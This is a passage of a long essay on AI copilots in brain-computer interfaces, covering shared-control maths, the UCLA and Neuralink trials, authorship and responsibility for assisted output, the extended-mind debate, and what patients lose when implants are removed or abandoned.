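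A mild version of this is already in use. Bradford Smith, who has ALS and cannot speak, received a Neuralink implant in November 2024 and types by moving a cursor with it. t3n's *Neuralink-Patient enthüllt* reports that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, suggested replies for him in conversation and drafted some of his answers on X. Smith told his readers that he was typing directly from his brain, and one of them remarked on the polished wording and punctuation. Eran Klein, a neurologist at the University of Washington who studies the ethics of implants, told t3n that users face a trade-off between speed and accuracy. Even an error-free draft can be inaccurate if it differs from what Smith would have written if typing were easy for him.

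### Sharing control of a movement

With a cursor or a robot arm, the AI can influence the action while it is happening. Shared control is an arrangement in which the user's signal and an AI's estimate of the user's goal jointly determine the output. In its simplest form,

output = a × user signal + (1 − a) × AI estimate

where each term is a direction and a speed, and a is the user's share of control, between 0 and 1. At a = 1 the user has full control. At a = 0 the machine drives itself.

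Lowering *a* reduces the effect of noise in the brain signal. If the AI has identified the right goal and *a* is 0.5, the cursor shakes half as much and heads more directly to the target. If the AI has identified the wrong goal, the user has to counteract the AI's signal. Suppose a woman wants to move the cursor to a target on her right, but the AI estimates that she wants the one straight above. The table assumes that both signals have the same top speed.

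| User's share (a) | Noise remaining from the brain signal | Error in direction if she aims at her target | Top speed toward her target if she steers against the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0° | 100% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 14° | 77% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 34° | 45% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 45° | 0%; she can only hold the cursor still |
| 0.2 | 20% | 76° | None; the cursor drifts up whatever she does |

Below a = 0.5, even her strongest push against the AI is too weak to cancel it. She can still correct the copilot if it keeps revising its estimate of her target, since her steady push to the right is evidence that the estimate is wrong. Many designs also vary a from moment to moment, giving the AI a larger share when it is more confident. This works well when the confidence is justified, but it leaves the user with the least power to correct the copilot when it is confident and wrong.

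### The UCLA copilot study

The best-known test of a BCI copilot comes from Jonathan Kao's laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), which published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in September 2025. According to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), Kao wanted an alternative to brain surgery. Four people took part, three with no motor impairment and one paralyzed from the waist down. Each wore a cap of scalp electrodes, and a decoder turned the recordings into movements of a cursor or a robot arm. An AI system used a camera to observe those movements, estimated what the person was trying to do without tracking their eyes, and helped them do it.

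In the cursor task, participants had to hit eight targets and stay on each for at least half a second. In the arm task, they had to move four blocks on a table to assigned positions. All four participants were significantly faster with the copilot. The paralyzed participant moved the blocks in about six and a half minutes with the copilot and could not finish the task without it. His cursor performance improved almost fourfold, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis*.

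These are large gains from software alone, using a sensor that records a very blurred signal. However, someone paralyzed from the waist down can usually move a mouse by hand, so the study did not test the copilot on the people who most need such a device, those with no other way to control a cursor. Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer at Miguel Hernández University of Elche, told Science Media Centre Spain that the work was a proof of concept with a single patient, and that the tasks did not resemble daily life.

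Fernández also identified the hard part, which is working out what someone wants, such as a glass of water. Once a system has determined the goal, the movements that follow are fairly standard and AI can assist with them. The UCLA tasks made the goal easier to infer than it would be at home, because they offered a short list of possibilities. Choosing among eight targets requires only three bits of information, and a rough push in one direction rules out most of them. A kitchen counter has many more objects and several things to do with each.

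UCLA Samueli's account doesn't include how often the copilot chose the wrong goal. In the laboratory, such an error would mostly waste time, as the user dragged the cursor back or the arm put down the wrong block. An arm holding hot soup could cause harm before the user could redirect it. It would also help to know how well the copilot performs when it receives random signals instead of a person's brain activity, since any blocks it still placed correctly would be attributable to the copilot rather than the user.

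### "Hey Neuralink"

In Neuralink's latest prototype, the AI does much more of the work. On October 29, 2026, the company released a video of a participant in its VOICE trial giving orders to a Grok agent through his implant. *Grok начал получать команды от мозга. Neuralink показала экспериментальный интерфейс будущего* (Antipov, 2026) describes how the user silently says "Hey Neuralink" and then states a task. The decoder turns this brain activity into a written command, and the agent carries it out on the computer by itself. In the demonstration, Grok took control of the screen and opened YouTube.

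The user was Kenneth Shock. Neuralink's engineers built most of the new features during a 72-hour session in his home. One feature sends synthetic speech straight into an iPhone call, and Shock used it to phone his wife, whom he had first got to know through phone calls.

Another feature detects when Shock is trying to speak. Previously, he had to press a physical button to start and stop the decoder, according to Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026). Removing the button helps someone who is losing control of his muscles. But pressing it also showed clearly that he wanted the decoder on, and now the software has to infer that too.

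凤凰网's *马斯克脑机接口最狠升级！Grok接入大脑，意念可操控AI了* (2026), a Chinese news article, argues for connecting an AI agent to a brain implant. A person who moves a cursor by thought may need dozens or hundreds of small steps to finish a task and has to watch every one. With an agent, they state what they want once. The article concludes that the agent gets around the implant's limited bandwidth without adding electrodes.

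This is right about effort, but the user's throughput stays the same. At one bit per character, the estimate that Zheng and Meister use for English, "open YouTube" conveys about 12 bits. The agent chooses everything else, such as which browser to open and what to click on. Hardly anyone would mind that for a request like this. "Reply to my brother" takes only a few more bits, but the agent would have to choose nearly all the words of the reply.

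Decoding mistakes also matter more when an agent acts on the result. Losing the first word of "Don't send it", for example, reverses the instruction. At Neuralink's reported error rate of 5.8%, a ten-word command would come through intact only 55% of the time if errors struck words independently. Real errors tend to cluster, so more commands would survive, and a capable agent can often guess what a garbled one meant. But that guess relies on what people usually ask for, so it has the same weakness as the language model that displayed "yes".

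Chip.pl notes that Neuralink has tested these features with one participant and has not published detailed figures on the accuracy of command recognition or the reliability of the link to Grok. The video shows that a person can start an agent with a speech implant, but it doesn't give an error rate. Users would want to know that rate before giving the agent access to a bank account.

### Whether the result feels like one's own

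A user might notice when an AI has taken over too much. Psychologists study this as the sense of agency, the experience of causing an action oneself. They can measure it by asking people directly, or indirectly through intentional binding. People tend to judge the time between a voluntary action and its effect as shorter than it is, so a change in that judgment may indicate a change in the sense of agency. Some researchers think the measure reflects a belief about cause and effect rather than agency itself.

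Coyle, Moore and colleagues (2012), in *I Did That!*, used intentional binding to study a computer that helped people point at targets with a mouse. Participants' sense of agency stayed intact with moderate help but declined beyond a certain level of assistance. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, found a similar decline as automation increased in a simulated flight task. These results suggest that people can detect heavy assistance but may not notice a moderate amount.

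With a BCI, the user's body doesn't move, so the user has less evidence of having caused an action. In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions* (Evans, Gale and colleagues, 2015), participants controlled a display with their brain activity while the experimenters sometimes changed it from what the decoder had produced. Participants felt less responsible for a well-controlled action if the change made it worse. If the change corrected a poorly controlled action, they could feel strongly that they had caused the result, and larger corrections could strengthen this feeling. A good copilot makes this kind of correction, so it could make users feel more in control while reducing how much they actually control.

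*Apparent Mental Causation* (Wegner and Wheatley, 1999) describes an older experiment that also used a shared cursor. A volunteer and an accomplice moved one mouse together over a screen full of small objects while the volunteer heard words through headphones. On some trials, the accomplice secretly forced the cursor to stop on a particular object. If the volunteer had heard that object's name a few seconds earlier, they were more likely to say they had meant to stop there. A system that displays a suggestion just before acting on it might have the same effect, though the experiment was small and its setup unusual.

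In *Sense of Agency for Intracortical Brain–Machine Interfaces*, Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues (2022) worked with a man with tetraplegia who had a brain implant, and varied whether the feedback matched the movement he had attempted. His motor cortex carried information about the mismatch and about whether he felt he had caused the movement. These signals also affected how well the interface worked. In principle, a future decoder could detect that an action felt wrong to its user and stop. One participant is too few to show that this would work for others.

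Most of these studies used brief movements with a clear goal. Someone who tried to say "no" will know that "yes" is wrong, but someone who wanted to say something kind to a friend has much less to compare with the kind sentence that appears. The feeling of authorship is probably least reliable for open-ended writing, where language models also contribute the most.

### Who answers for an assisted action

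If an AI-assisted message insults someone or an AI agent buys the wrong thing, the user may not have chosen the words or the purchase. Andreas Matthias described the general problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). People normally hold someone responsible for what a machine does if that person could control and foresee it. Matthias argued that when a machine learns, both the operator and the manufacturer may be unable to do so, and then nobody can fairly be blamed.

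The opposing view is that users take responsibility for a result by accepting it, as an executive does with a letter an assistant drafted. This works well for Smith's posts, which he could read before publishing them. It works less well for Harrell's live conversations, because a listener may see a wrong word before Harrell can correct it. He should be responsible only for the words he chooses not to correct. With the Grok agent, Shock would be responsible for his request and for any result he could reasonably have expected. It would be unfair to blame him for a step he neither saw nor had reason to predict, and the companies that built the decoder and the agent are better placed to prevent it.

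Acceptance also counts for less when refusing is tiring. A person who has to correct a sentence word by word with a neural cursor may let "close enough" pass, and Harrell marked about a quarter of his sentences as only mostly correct. He didn't necessarily disown those sentences, but a lack of correction is weaker evidence of agreement from him than from someone with a keyboard.

Authorship has been in doubt before when one person helped another communicate. In facilitated communication, which became popular around 1990, a helper supported the hand or arm of a nonspeaking person as they typed. Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues (1993), in *An Experimental Assessment of Facilitated Communication*, showed pictures to 12 people with autism and to their helpers, with neither able to see the other's picture. When the pictures differed, the typed answers never correctly named the autistic person's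 picture, and some named the helper's, although the helpers had sincerely believed that the words were not their own.

A BCI can be tested the same way, by asking the user to convey something the AI has no access to. Harrell in effect passed this test when he copied prompted sentences. The decoder got 99.2% of the words right without access to the prompts, which no language model could have predicted. His implant clearly transmits what he means to say. A reply that Grok drafts from the conversation so far would need separate testing, because the conversation contains enough for Grok to write a plausible answer without the user's input.

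Too much doubt about authorship would harm users as well. If doctors, courts or relatives attributed a BCI user's unwelcome statements to the software, the user would lose much of what the implant had restored. Antipov reports that Neuralink's engineers tested an optional greeting that tells the other person on a phone call about the assistive technology. The greeting could explain a pause or an odd word, but it might also give a skeptical listener a reason to dismiss what follows.

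Assistance lets people with paralysis do more of what they want, which is a good answer to much of this worry. Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first implant recipient, spent eight years paralyzed from the neck down, using a stick in his mouth to tap a screen. "I just draw in resources and give nothing out," he said of that life, according to Vance in *The Merge*. He wanted to send texts, shop and play video games again. In the University of Illinois' *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis* (2025), one of the UCLA study's co-authors argues that a copilot could let people do daily tasks that now require constant help from caregivers. NIH reports that Harrell, speaking through his implant, said it lets him communicate "more in my natural way" than any other technology he has tried.

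The reply is strong because the realistic alternative to AI assistance is often help from another person. Before his implant, Harrell depended on an expert interpreter, who also had to guess at unclear words. A caregiver can also misjudge what someone wants and fetch the wrong cup. Even a copilot that performs much of a movement can give someone more control over their day than these arrangements do.

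But a user can have more control over their day and less over a particular sentence, and how much each matters depends on what is at stake. Someone may be happy for an agent to choose the browser and every click on the way to a video, but want every word to be their own when a doctor asks whether to continue treatment. A fixed value of a, or a language model with the same weight in every conversation, cannot suit both situations. The user would need a way to change the setting with the same weak signal that made the assistance necessary.

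## When an outside system counts as part of a mind

Someone who uses an AI copilot every day may stop experiencing it as outside help. Philosophers have argued since the 1990s about whether a device used this way could be part of its user's mind rather than just a tool. The answer affects, for example, whether a company that shuts down an unprofitable implant is withdrawing a product or damaging a person.

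### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, start from the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape mentally takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Rotating it on the screen with a button takes about 300, including the time to choose the button, and players often press it to find out whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a future player whose neural implant rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. They expect readers to accept the implant's work as part of the player's thinking. The button does the same job, so they ask why its work should count differently just because it happens outside the skull.

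Their parity principle generalizes the example. If a part of the world does something that people would readily call cognitive had it happened in the head, it is part of the cognitive process, wherever it is located.

The best-known example is about belief. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, since people hold most of their beliefs without attending to them. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry did for him what memory did for her.

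A skeptic could say that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers reply that this adds a needless step to the explanation, just as it would be needless to explain Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory. They also imagine a twin who is identical to Otto from the skin inward but has written "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake. Because the twin walks to the wrong street, Clark and Chalmers conclude that the two men had different beliefs despite having identical brains. The skeptic would still say that both men believed the same thing until they looked in their notebooks.

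"The Extended Mind" gives a better answer to the objection that a notebook is too loosely connected to its owner. Otto could lose his notebook, but Inga could also lose her memories if she drank too much or a surgeon tampered with her brain. Inga's memory does have a much faster link to the rest of her mind, so the paper introduces Lucy, whose biological memory has a slow link but who still believes what she can recall. If that is right, a system does not need a fast link to be part of a mind, and an implant would not need to carry information faster than speech to qualify.

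Clark and Chalmers identify four conditions that make Otto's case convincing. First, his notebook is constantly available, and he rarely acts without consulting it when its contents are relevant. Second, he can easily get information from it. Third, he automatically endorses what he reads there. Fourth, each entry is there because he consciously endorsed it in the past. They call this fourth condition "arguable" because people might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. The conditions can be met to different degrees, and in 1998 they expected the internet to fail several of them for most people.

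### Applying the conditions to a chatbot and an implant

| Condition | Otto's notebook | Chatbot with memory | Harrell's speech implant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant availability | Yes | Usually, if the connection, the account and the company all last | About five hours a day on average, once a care partner has connected it |
| Easy access | Yes | Yes, but software often picks which memories to use | Yes, at 56 words per minute |
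| Automatic endorsement | Yes | Many users do; many should not | No; he checks and rates the sentences |
| Past endorsement | Yes, he wrote every entry | Yes for facts the user entered; no for new claims | Does not apply, since it stores none of his beliefs |

The implant meets the four conditions poorly, even though it sits inside Harrell's skull. This is partly because the conditions concern stored beliefs, whereas the implant takes part in a process, as the Tetris button does. The parity principle is a fairer test. Under it, the language model has the best claim of any part of the system to be cognitive, which is odd because it runs on a computer outside his body. The model chooses between likely sentences, which people do in their heads. The electrodes carry commands that once went to his tongue and lips, and most people regard nerves and muscles as carrying out a thought rather than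 having one. But if the model were part of his mind, its mistakes would be his own, and that is hard to accept when he did not choose the words.

Whether a chatbot's external memory counts as part of its mind depends in large part on who or what decides to consult it. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) built a test case called Digital Andy by connecting a GPT model to 58 of Clark's publications. When a user asks a question, a separate program finds the paragraphs closest to it in meaning and adds up to 20 of them to the prompt. The setup looks a lot like Otto and his notebook, with the language model in Otto's place.

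Smart and colleagues had two doubts about Digital Andy. The first was that its outside memory was partly redundant, because the model already contained a fair amount of information about Clark from its training. They were inclined to dismiss this doubt at first, because a person who can multiply in their head may still be thinking with pen and paper when they use them. The second was that Otto decides to open his notebook, while Digital Andy receives passages that another program has chosen. They concluded that Digital Andy was not an extended system. The second doubt is weaker for newer AI agents, which can decide when to search. It remains a problem for their human users, who often don't know which stored facts the software has used or left out.

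### Endorsing what an AI has only just written

Otto trusts his notebook because he wrote the entries. An AI system can produce a claim that its user has never considered, and may produce a different one after its maker updates it.

In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) conclude that when people use a language model well, it fails the classical conditions for being part of a mind. Good users check its output, so the model is "consulted, not extended". The paper cites research from 2024 in which models usually stated 80% to 100% confidence, whether or not they were right. Margondai and colleagues prefer the term "AI extenders", from José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold, for systems that add to a person's abilities without requiring automatic trust.

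The argument may set too high a standard, since people don't automatically endorse their biological memories either. Someone who half remembers a phone number will check it, and nobody concludes that the memory was outside their mind. Whether the person can tell when to check matters more. People have a lifetime of experience with their own memory, and a vague recollection usually feels vague, whereas a model's false statement can read exactly like a true one.

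The past-endorsement condition is harder for an AI to satisfy, but dropping it has strange consequences. Suppose a woman accepts everything her chatbot tells her. If being ready to look up and accept an answer is enough for belief, she already believes the chatbot's answers to questions she has never thought of. Many models give different answers when the same question is worded differently, so she would believe both answers. A simpler view is that she believes an answer once she has read and accepted it.

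Updates create a similar problem. If Otto's twin has a different belief because his notebook is different, then a company could change a user's beliefs overnight by changing the model, without the user having any new experiences. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe an entry that someone else had slipped into his notebook, but deliberately leave the question open. They say the mere possibility of tampering doesn't disqualify the notebook, because brain surgery is possible too. However, companies routinely change their commercial AI systems.

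On the most defensible reading, a model that generates new claims does not, as a whole, meet the endorsement conditions. A record of claims the user has considered and accepted could meet them, provided nobody else can rewrite it without the user noticing. Such a record would be a close digital equivalent of Otto's notebook, but it is much less than people usually mean by merging with AI.

*Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) defends a more generous view. Its three criteria are that the person and the AI adapt to each other, that the AI performs the same function as the mental process it replaces, and that the two are causally coupled. Anyone who denies that such an AI is part of the user's mind must either reject functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by what they do, or name something the AI still lacks. Independence from its maker's control is a reasonable candidate.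 Nobody can routinely replace a million people's memories with a new version, so an AI that its maker can replace in this way does not function quite as memory does. A functionalist can count that as a relevant difference.

Some AI systems also influence what their users want to do. Otto already wanted to see the exhibition, and his notebook only told him where to go. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) coins the word "midtended" for cases in which generative AI helps form a person's intention, as it can in drawing and writing. A writer who accepts a suggested paragraph may not have planned it before it appeared, and endorses it only afterward. Wegner and Wheatley's shared-cursor experiment suggests that people can mistake this kind of acceptance for having intended the result all along.

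### Clark on living with generative AI

In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark argues that people have always built thinking systems out of brains, bodies and tools, and that complaints about new tools go back at least to Plato's worry that writing would weaken memory. He thinks a person's unaided brain was never the right standard for measuring what AI adds or takes away. He cites the board game Go, in which people began to make more original moves after computers surpassed the best human players, and were not just copying the machines.

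Clark thinks that to get the benefits, users must learn which outputs to trust and on which subjects, and how to question a system instead of taking its first answer. He calls the wider practice "extended cognitive hygiene". *Doom Researching* (2026) compares it with being careful about what we let into our biological minds. The paper also distinguishes a researcher who uses AI to find a reference or convert a unit from one who lets it decide which questions matter. According to New Scientist, Clark also worries that people who extend their minds into online services become vulnerable if those services go down.

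These skills don't fit easily with automatic endorsement. Someone who questions every output treats the AI as a witness, not as their own memory. A user can reconcile the two by trusting a system only in subjects where it has proved reliable, so that they stop checking its unit conversions but still check its legal advice. Clark seems to expect something like this. In an interview quoted by Downes, he said that outside information counts as part of a person's mind if it is "properly integrated" with what the biological core knows, and that people would get used to extending their minds with more personalized AI. In *Position*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) go further and would treat AI as part of the self for safety purposes, with person and machine regulating each other.

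### Coupling and constitution

The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa think the argument rests on a mistake. They accept that Otto's notebook is closely coupled to his thinking, but deny that this makes it part of his thinking. The metal strip in a thermostat bends because of the air temperature, but the bending happens only in the strip. They parody Clark's reasoning with a pencil that thought 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to a mathematician.

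Adams and Aizawa also propose that a process is cognitive only if it involves representations that have meaning of their own, which they call non-derived content. The marks "53rd Street" mean something only because English speakers agree on it, whereas the meaning of a memory in Inga's brain doesn't depend on any convention. Defenders of the extended mind answer that no single neuron thinks either, so the fact that a pencil can't think doesn't show that it can't be part of a system that thinks. They add that people sometimes reason with conventional symbols in their heads, for example by picturing a diagram.

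*The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* discusses a related worry, "cognitive bloat", that almost anything a person uses could become part of their mind if causal coupling is enough. It replies that the coupling must be reliable and persistent, as in Clark and Chalmers's conditions. This excludes a guidebook that someone consults once, but it doesn't answer Adams and Aizawa, because a kettle can be a reliable cause without being part of anyone's mind. The parity principle is a better reply because it requires the outside part to do cognitive work, not just to be connected.

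AI is a harder case than the notebook because it is disputed whether a language model's internal states have meaning of their own. If they do not, the model fails Adams and Aizawa's test, as the notebook does. If they do, the model passes, but it might then be a second thinker rather than part of the user's mind. Clark has held that human thinking stays centered on the organism, which remains its most active element. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* describes the reverse possibility, in which a machine is at the center and extends its own processing through people. An automated system that prompts a person to label a picture or approve a payment may be closer to that case than to Otto's.

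In *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004), Robert Rupert argues for a more modest alternative, that cognition is embedded. On this view, cognition depends heavily on tools, often in surprising ways, but takes place inside the organism. As *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* notes, the two sides agree that people rely on their surroundings but disagree about whether any of those surroundings are literally parts of the mind.

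Rupert's evidence comes from experiments on memory. People who have learned pairs of names usually find it harder to learn new partners for the same names, because the old pairs interfere. Otto can write the new pairs on a fresh page of his notebook with no interference. Human memory has many such quirks, few of which notebooks share, so Rupert sees little scientific value in grouping the two.

In *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, Clark replies by imagining aliens that store some memories as exact images and interpret them later as if seeing them again. These images are as inert as notebook entries, but readers would probably still count them as part of the aliens' minds, so human quirks can't be essential to memory in general. The problem with this kind of reply, as Mark Sprevak pointed out in *Extended Cognition and Functionalism* (2009), is that a definition of memory loose enough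 to cover every imaginable alien also covers many objects that nobody wants to call part of a mind. Rupert's view seems the better guide for psychologists, because it predicts the same behavior and distinguishes two kinds of storage that work differently.

Brie Gertler questions a different step in Clark and Chalmers's argument, the claim that standing beliefs are part of the mind. A standing belief is one that a person holds without thinking about it, and Clark and Chalmers need the entry in Otto's notebook to count as one. Gertler would rather give up the claim about standing beliefs than let the mind extend so far. Her worry is more pressing now than when the example was a notebook. If a computer stored someone's beliefs and wishes, made plans from them and carried out the plans overnight, the same reasoning might count the plans as that person's own thoughts. She also argues from privileged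 access, the special way in which people know their own minds, because anyone who picks up the notebook can learn what it contains as well as Otto can.

### Looking for the mind's edge with Markov blankets

Some philosophers hoped that mathematics could settle the argument. In a network of variables that influence one another, the Markov blanket of a variable X is a set of neighbors that makes everything else irrelevant to predicting X:

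P(X | blanket, everything else) = P(X | blanket)

The Markov blanket of X includes its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. If X is a brain state, one might intuitively treat the senses and muscles as its blanket and the world as everything else.

Clark quotes Jakob Hohwy as placing the start of the mind where sensory receptors deliver their input and its end mainly in the spinal cord, where the brain's predictions about movement go out. A notebook would then be outside the mind. Clark accepts that people have boundaries of this kind, called Markov blankets, but thinks each person has more than one. A cell has a blanket, and so do an organ, a whole person, and perhaps a person with glasses. Which one to call the edge of the mind depends on what one is trying to explain.

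Kirchhoff and Kiverstein (2019) make a more ambitious proposal in *How to determine the boundaries of the mind*. They use Markov blankets as a precise criterion that does not assume an answer to the extended-mind debate, and they conclude that the mind has nested boundaries that sometimes include things in the environment. They also argue against an objection from Chalmers himself, who came to see perception and action as interfaces that separate a mind from the world. On this view, Otto's notebook would stay outside his mind because he has to read it. The objection would also apply to Harrell's screen, but not to an implant that wrote information directly into the brain.

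Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, argue that the mathematics cannot establish whether an outside system is part of a mind. They distinguish "Pearl blankets", which statisticians find in a model, from "Friston blankets", which followers of the neuroscientist Karl Friston treat as real boundaries in the world. A blanket depends on which variables the modeler included and which one they started from. Treating a boundary in a model as a boundary in the world requires further assumptions, which Bruineberg and colleagues accuse Kirchhoff and Kiverstein of passing over.

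Their example is the knee-jerk reflex. A patient's leg can kick because the brain sends a command or because a doctor taps the knee with a hammer. Both act on the same neurons in the spinal cord. The hammer is therefore another cause of the command's effect, which puts it in the Markov blanket of the motor command. This is statistically correct, because if the spinal neurons have fired, learning that the hammer struck makes a command from the brain less likely. But nobody would conclude that the hammer is part of the patient's boundary with the world.

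Harrell's implant has the same structure. His neural signal and the language model both influence the sentence on the screen, so the model falls within the blanket of his signal, in the same position as the hammer. This would be true whether the model expressed what he meant or overrode it.

*Extended active inference* reports that its formal model vindicates the parity principle, because learning in the environment and learning in the agent take equivalent forms. The criticism applies here too, since two processes can have the same equations without being parts of one mind. Markov blankets are still useful once a boundary has been chosen for other reasons. For instance, Critch's measures of infiltration and exfiltration estimate what leaks across a boundary that has already been specified.

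### Whether the person would survive a merge

If minds can extend into devices, a merge might simply make a person larger. Clark and Chalmers say something close to this about Otto, whom they regard as a biological organism combined with outside resources. The philosopher Susan Schneider thinks a more radical merge could kill the person who chose it. In *Artificial You* (2019), she argues against enthusiasts who expect to replace more and more of the brain with AI components and perhaps eventually upload themselves.

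Many of these enthusiasts believe that a person is a pattern of information processing, and that the material running it does not matter. Schneider asks them to imagine a machine that copies a woman's pattern into a computer and leaves her unharmed. The woman and the copy start with the same pattern, but they will have different experiences from then on and cannot both be the original person. Sharing her pattern is therefore not enough to make the copy her. If the machine had destroyed her brain during the scan, the copy would be no more her than if she had survived, even though it sincerely claimed to be her.

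The natural fix is to require physical continuity as well, so that a person must follow one unbroken path through space and time. This rules out survival by uploading, but less drastic merges are still a problem because they are meant to change how someone thinks. A person who adds enough new abilities and removes enough old habits no longer has the original pattern. Schneider does not claim to know where the limit is, but she argues that customers could cross it without anyone noticing, since the resulting being would remember the decision and be pleased with it.

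The strongest opposing tradition is psychological. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), argued that what matters in survival is a chain of overlapping memories, intentions and character traits. If a person split into two people, each connected to the original in this way, Parfit thought this would be about as good as ordinary survival, even though neither could be identical to the original. On this view, Schneider's copying case shows only that the copy isn't numerically the same person, which Parfit would grant and consider unimportant. Many people find this hard to accept when they imagine being the one left in the scanner.

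A merge could still be unsafe on Parfit's view, because the links between a person's earlier and later selves can weaken. A merge that replaced most of someone's values in a week would break more of those links than 40 years of ordinary life. On his account, people choosing a merge should ask how much of their memory and character would carry over, which an experiment could at least measure.

Others reply that gradual change solves the problem. If surgeons replaced one neuron with a chip that did the same job, the patient would surely survive, and it is hard to see why the next replacement would be fatal. But a series of steps that each look harmless can add up to a large change, just as pulling out one hair at a time can eventually make a man bald. The argument also assumes that each chip copies what the old neuron did, whereas the purpose of a merge is to do something new.

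Clark compares humans to metamorphic insects. A caterpillar becomes a butterfly with a different body, diet and way of moving, yet biologists treat the two as stages of one animal. Clark thinks humans are "mentally metamorphic" and persist as their tools change. The example makes a good case that survival does not require a fixed boundary. But a caterpillar's genes direct its change as part of its normal life, and a person whose new parts follow a company's development plan has no equivalent guarantee of persisting. People, unlike caterpillars, also have opinions about which of their traits should survive.

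Schneider's argument is strong against uploading and replacing large parts of the brain, but weak against today's implants, which leave nearly all of the brain in place. Adding an AI system to an intact brain would be an intermediate case, in which the danger comes less from the AI than from what the brain stops doing once the AI is there. Schneider (2024) has since turned to a looser kind of merging that requires no surgery, in which many people become nodes in a "global brain network" of AI services.

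### People who felt changed by an implant

Thought experiments can be compared with what patients report. NeuroVista, an American company, built an implant that warned people with epilepsy when a seizure was likely. Electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded its activity without stimulating it, software estimated the risk, and a handheld unit showed the risk as a colored light. Surgeons in Australia implanted the device in 15 people, and the predictions were good enough to switch on the warnings for 10 of them (Cook, O'Brien and colleagues, 2013).

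Frederic Gilbert and colleagues interviewed six of the participants for *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2019). Some felt more confident and more in control of their lives, while others were distressed by the device and felt they had lost control. One woman, known as Patient 6, trusted its warnings enough to plan her days around them. She said that the device had become part of her and that she had found herself with it. When NeuroVista ran out of money, she resisted having it removed for as long as she could, and after the removal she told Gilbert that she had lost herself.

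Gilbert, Ienca and Cook (2023) later published a study of one participant from the same trial, based on interviews over six years. She described a new sense of being able to act after the device was implanted and lasting trauma after it was removed. Gilbert and his colleagues believed this was the first reported case of its kind and raised the possibility that removing the device had violated her rights.

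Patient 6's device meets most of Clark and Chalmers's conditions. It was always with her, she could check it at a glance, and she acted on what it showed. It fails the condition that she had consciously endorsed the information in the past, because each forecast was new to her, but ordinary perception fails that condition too. She had a better case for calling the device part of how her mind worked than most chatbot users have for their chatbots. Her feeling that it had become part of her is weaker evidence than the way she used it, because people also say that they lost part of themselves when a marriage ends. It is also hard to tell a changed self from a safer life, since someone who no longer fears a sudden seizure may well go out more and feel like a different person.

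Studies of stimulating implants, which have write access, have also had mixed results. Schüpbach and colleagues (2006) interviewed 29 people with Parkinson's disease before and after they received deep brain stimulation, in which electrodes deliver current to structures far below the cortex. Afterward, 19 felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves, although their movement had improved. Gilbert and colleagues (2017) interviewed 17 people with the same disease and treatment. Some felt estranged from themselves and others did not. Parkinson's disease and changes in medication can also affect personality, so the stimulation may not have caused all of these feelings.

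Haeusermann and colleagues (2021) found less change with a more automated device, an epilepsy implant that detects abnormal activity and stimulates the brain in response. They interviewed 12 patients and their caregivers, who generally did not think the implant had altered the patients' personality or sense of self, though it had affected how the patients understood their illness. Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018) reviewed the literature on deep brain stimulation and concluded that ethicists' claims about personality change went far beyond the evidence. Patient 6's case shows that an implant can become central to someone's identity, but samples of six to 29 people are too small to show how often this happens.

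### When removal or an update would be an injury

In 1998, Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with someone's environment could sometimes have the same moral significance as interfering with their person. J. Adam Carter and Orestis Palermos developed the idea in *Is Having Your Computer Compromised a Personal Assault?* (2016). If a device is part of someone's mind, damaging it harms the person directly, as a blow to the head would, and treating it as damaged property understates the harm.

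A company that owns a device can normally ask for it back, but a surgeon who wants to remove healthy brain tissue needs the patient's consent, regardless of how the tissue got its value. If Patient 6's implant belonged in the same category as that tissue, NeuroVista would have had to justify removing it, and its lack of money would explain the removal but not excuse it. There could still be good reasons to take an implant out, such as an infection, just as there can be for removing part of an organ.

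Removing a device can be a serious wrong even if the extended-mind thesis is false. Taking a blind person's cane is cruel whether or not the cane is part of the person, and Rupert's embedded view can explain how much people lose when they lose a tool their thinking depends on. Ian Burkhart used a brain implant in an Ohio trial to move his paralyzed hand, and he lost that ability when the study ended and surgeons removed the implant in 2021. Most people would call that a loss without first deciding whether the implant was part of his mind. The extended-mind thesis adds a reason to treat the loss as an injury, for which a refund or an equivalent device may not be adequate compensation.

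A device can also stay in place and stop being useful. IEEE Spectrum reported in 2022 that Second Sight had abandoned its retinal implant, leaving more than 350 recipients without repairs or upgrades. A software change could do similar damage when an implant depends on AI. If a new language model made Harrell's decoder produce blander sentences, he would have a harder time saying what he meant, even though the electrodes had not changed.

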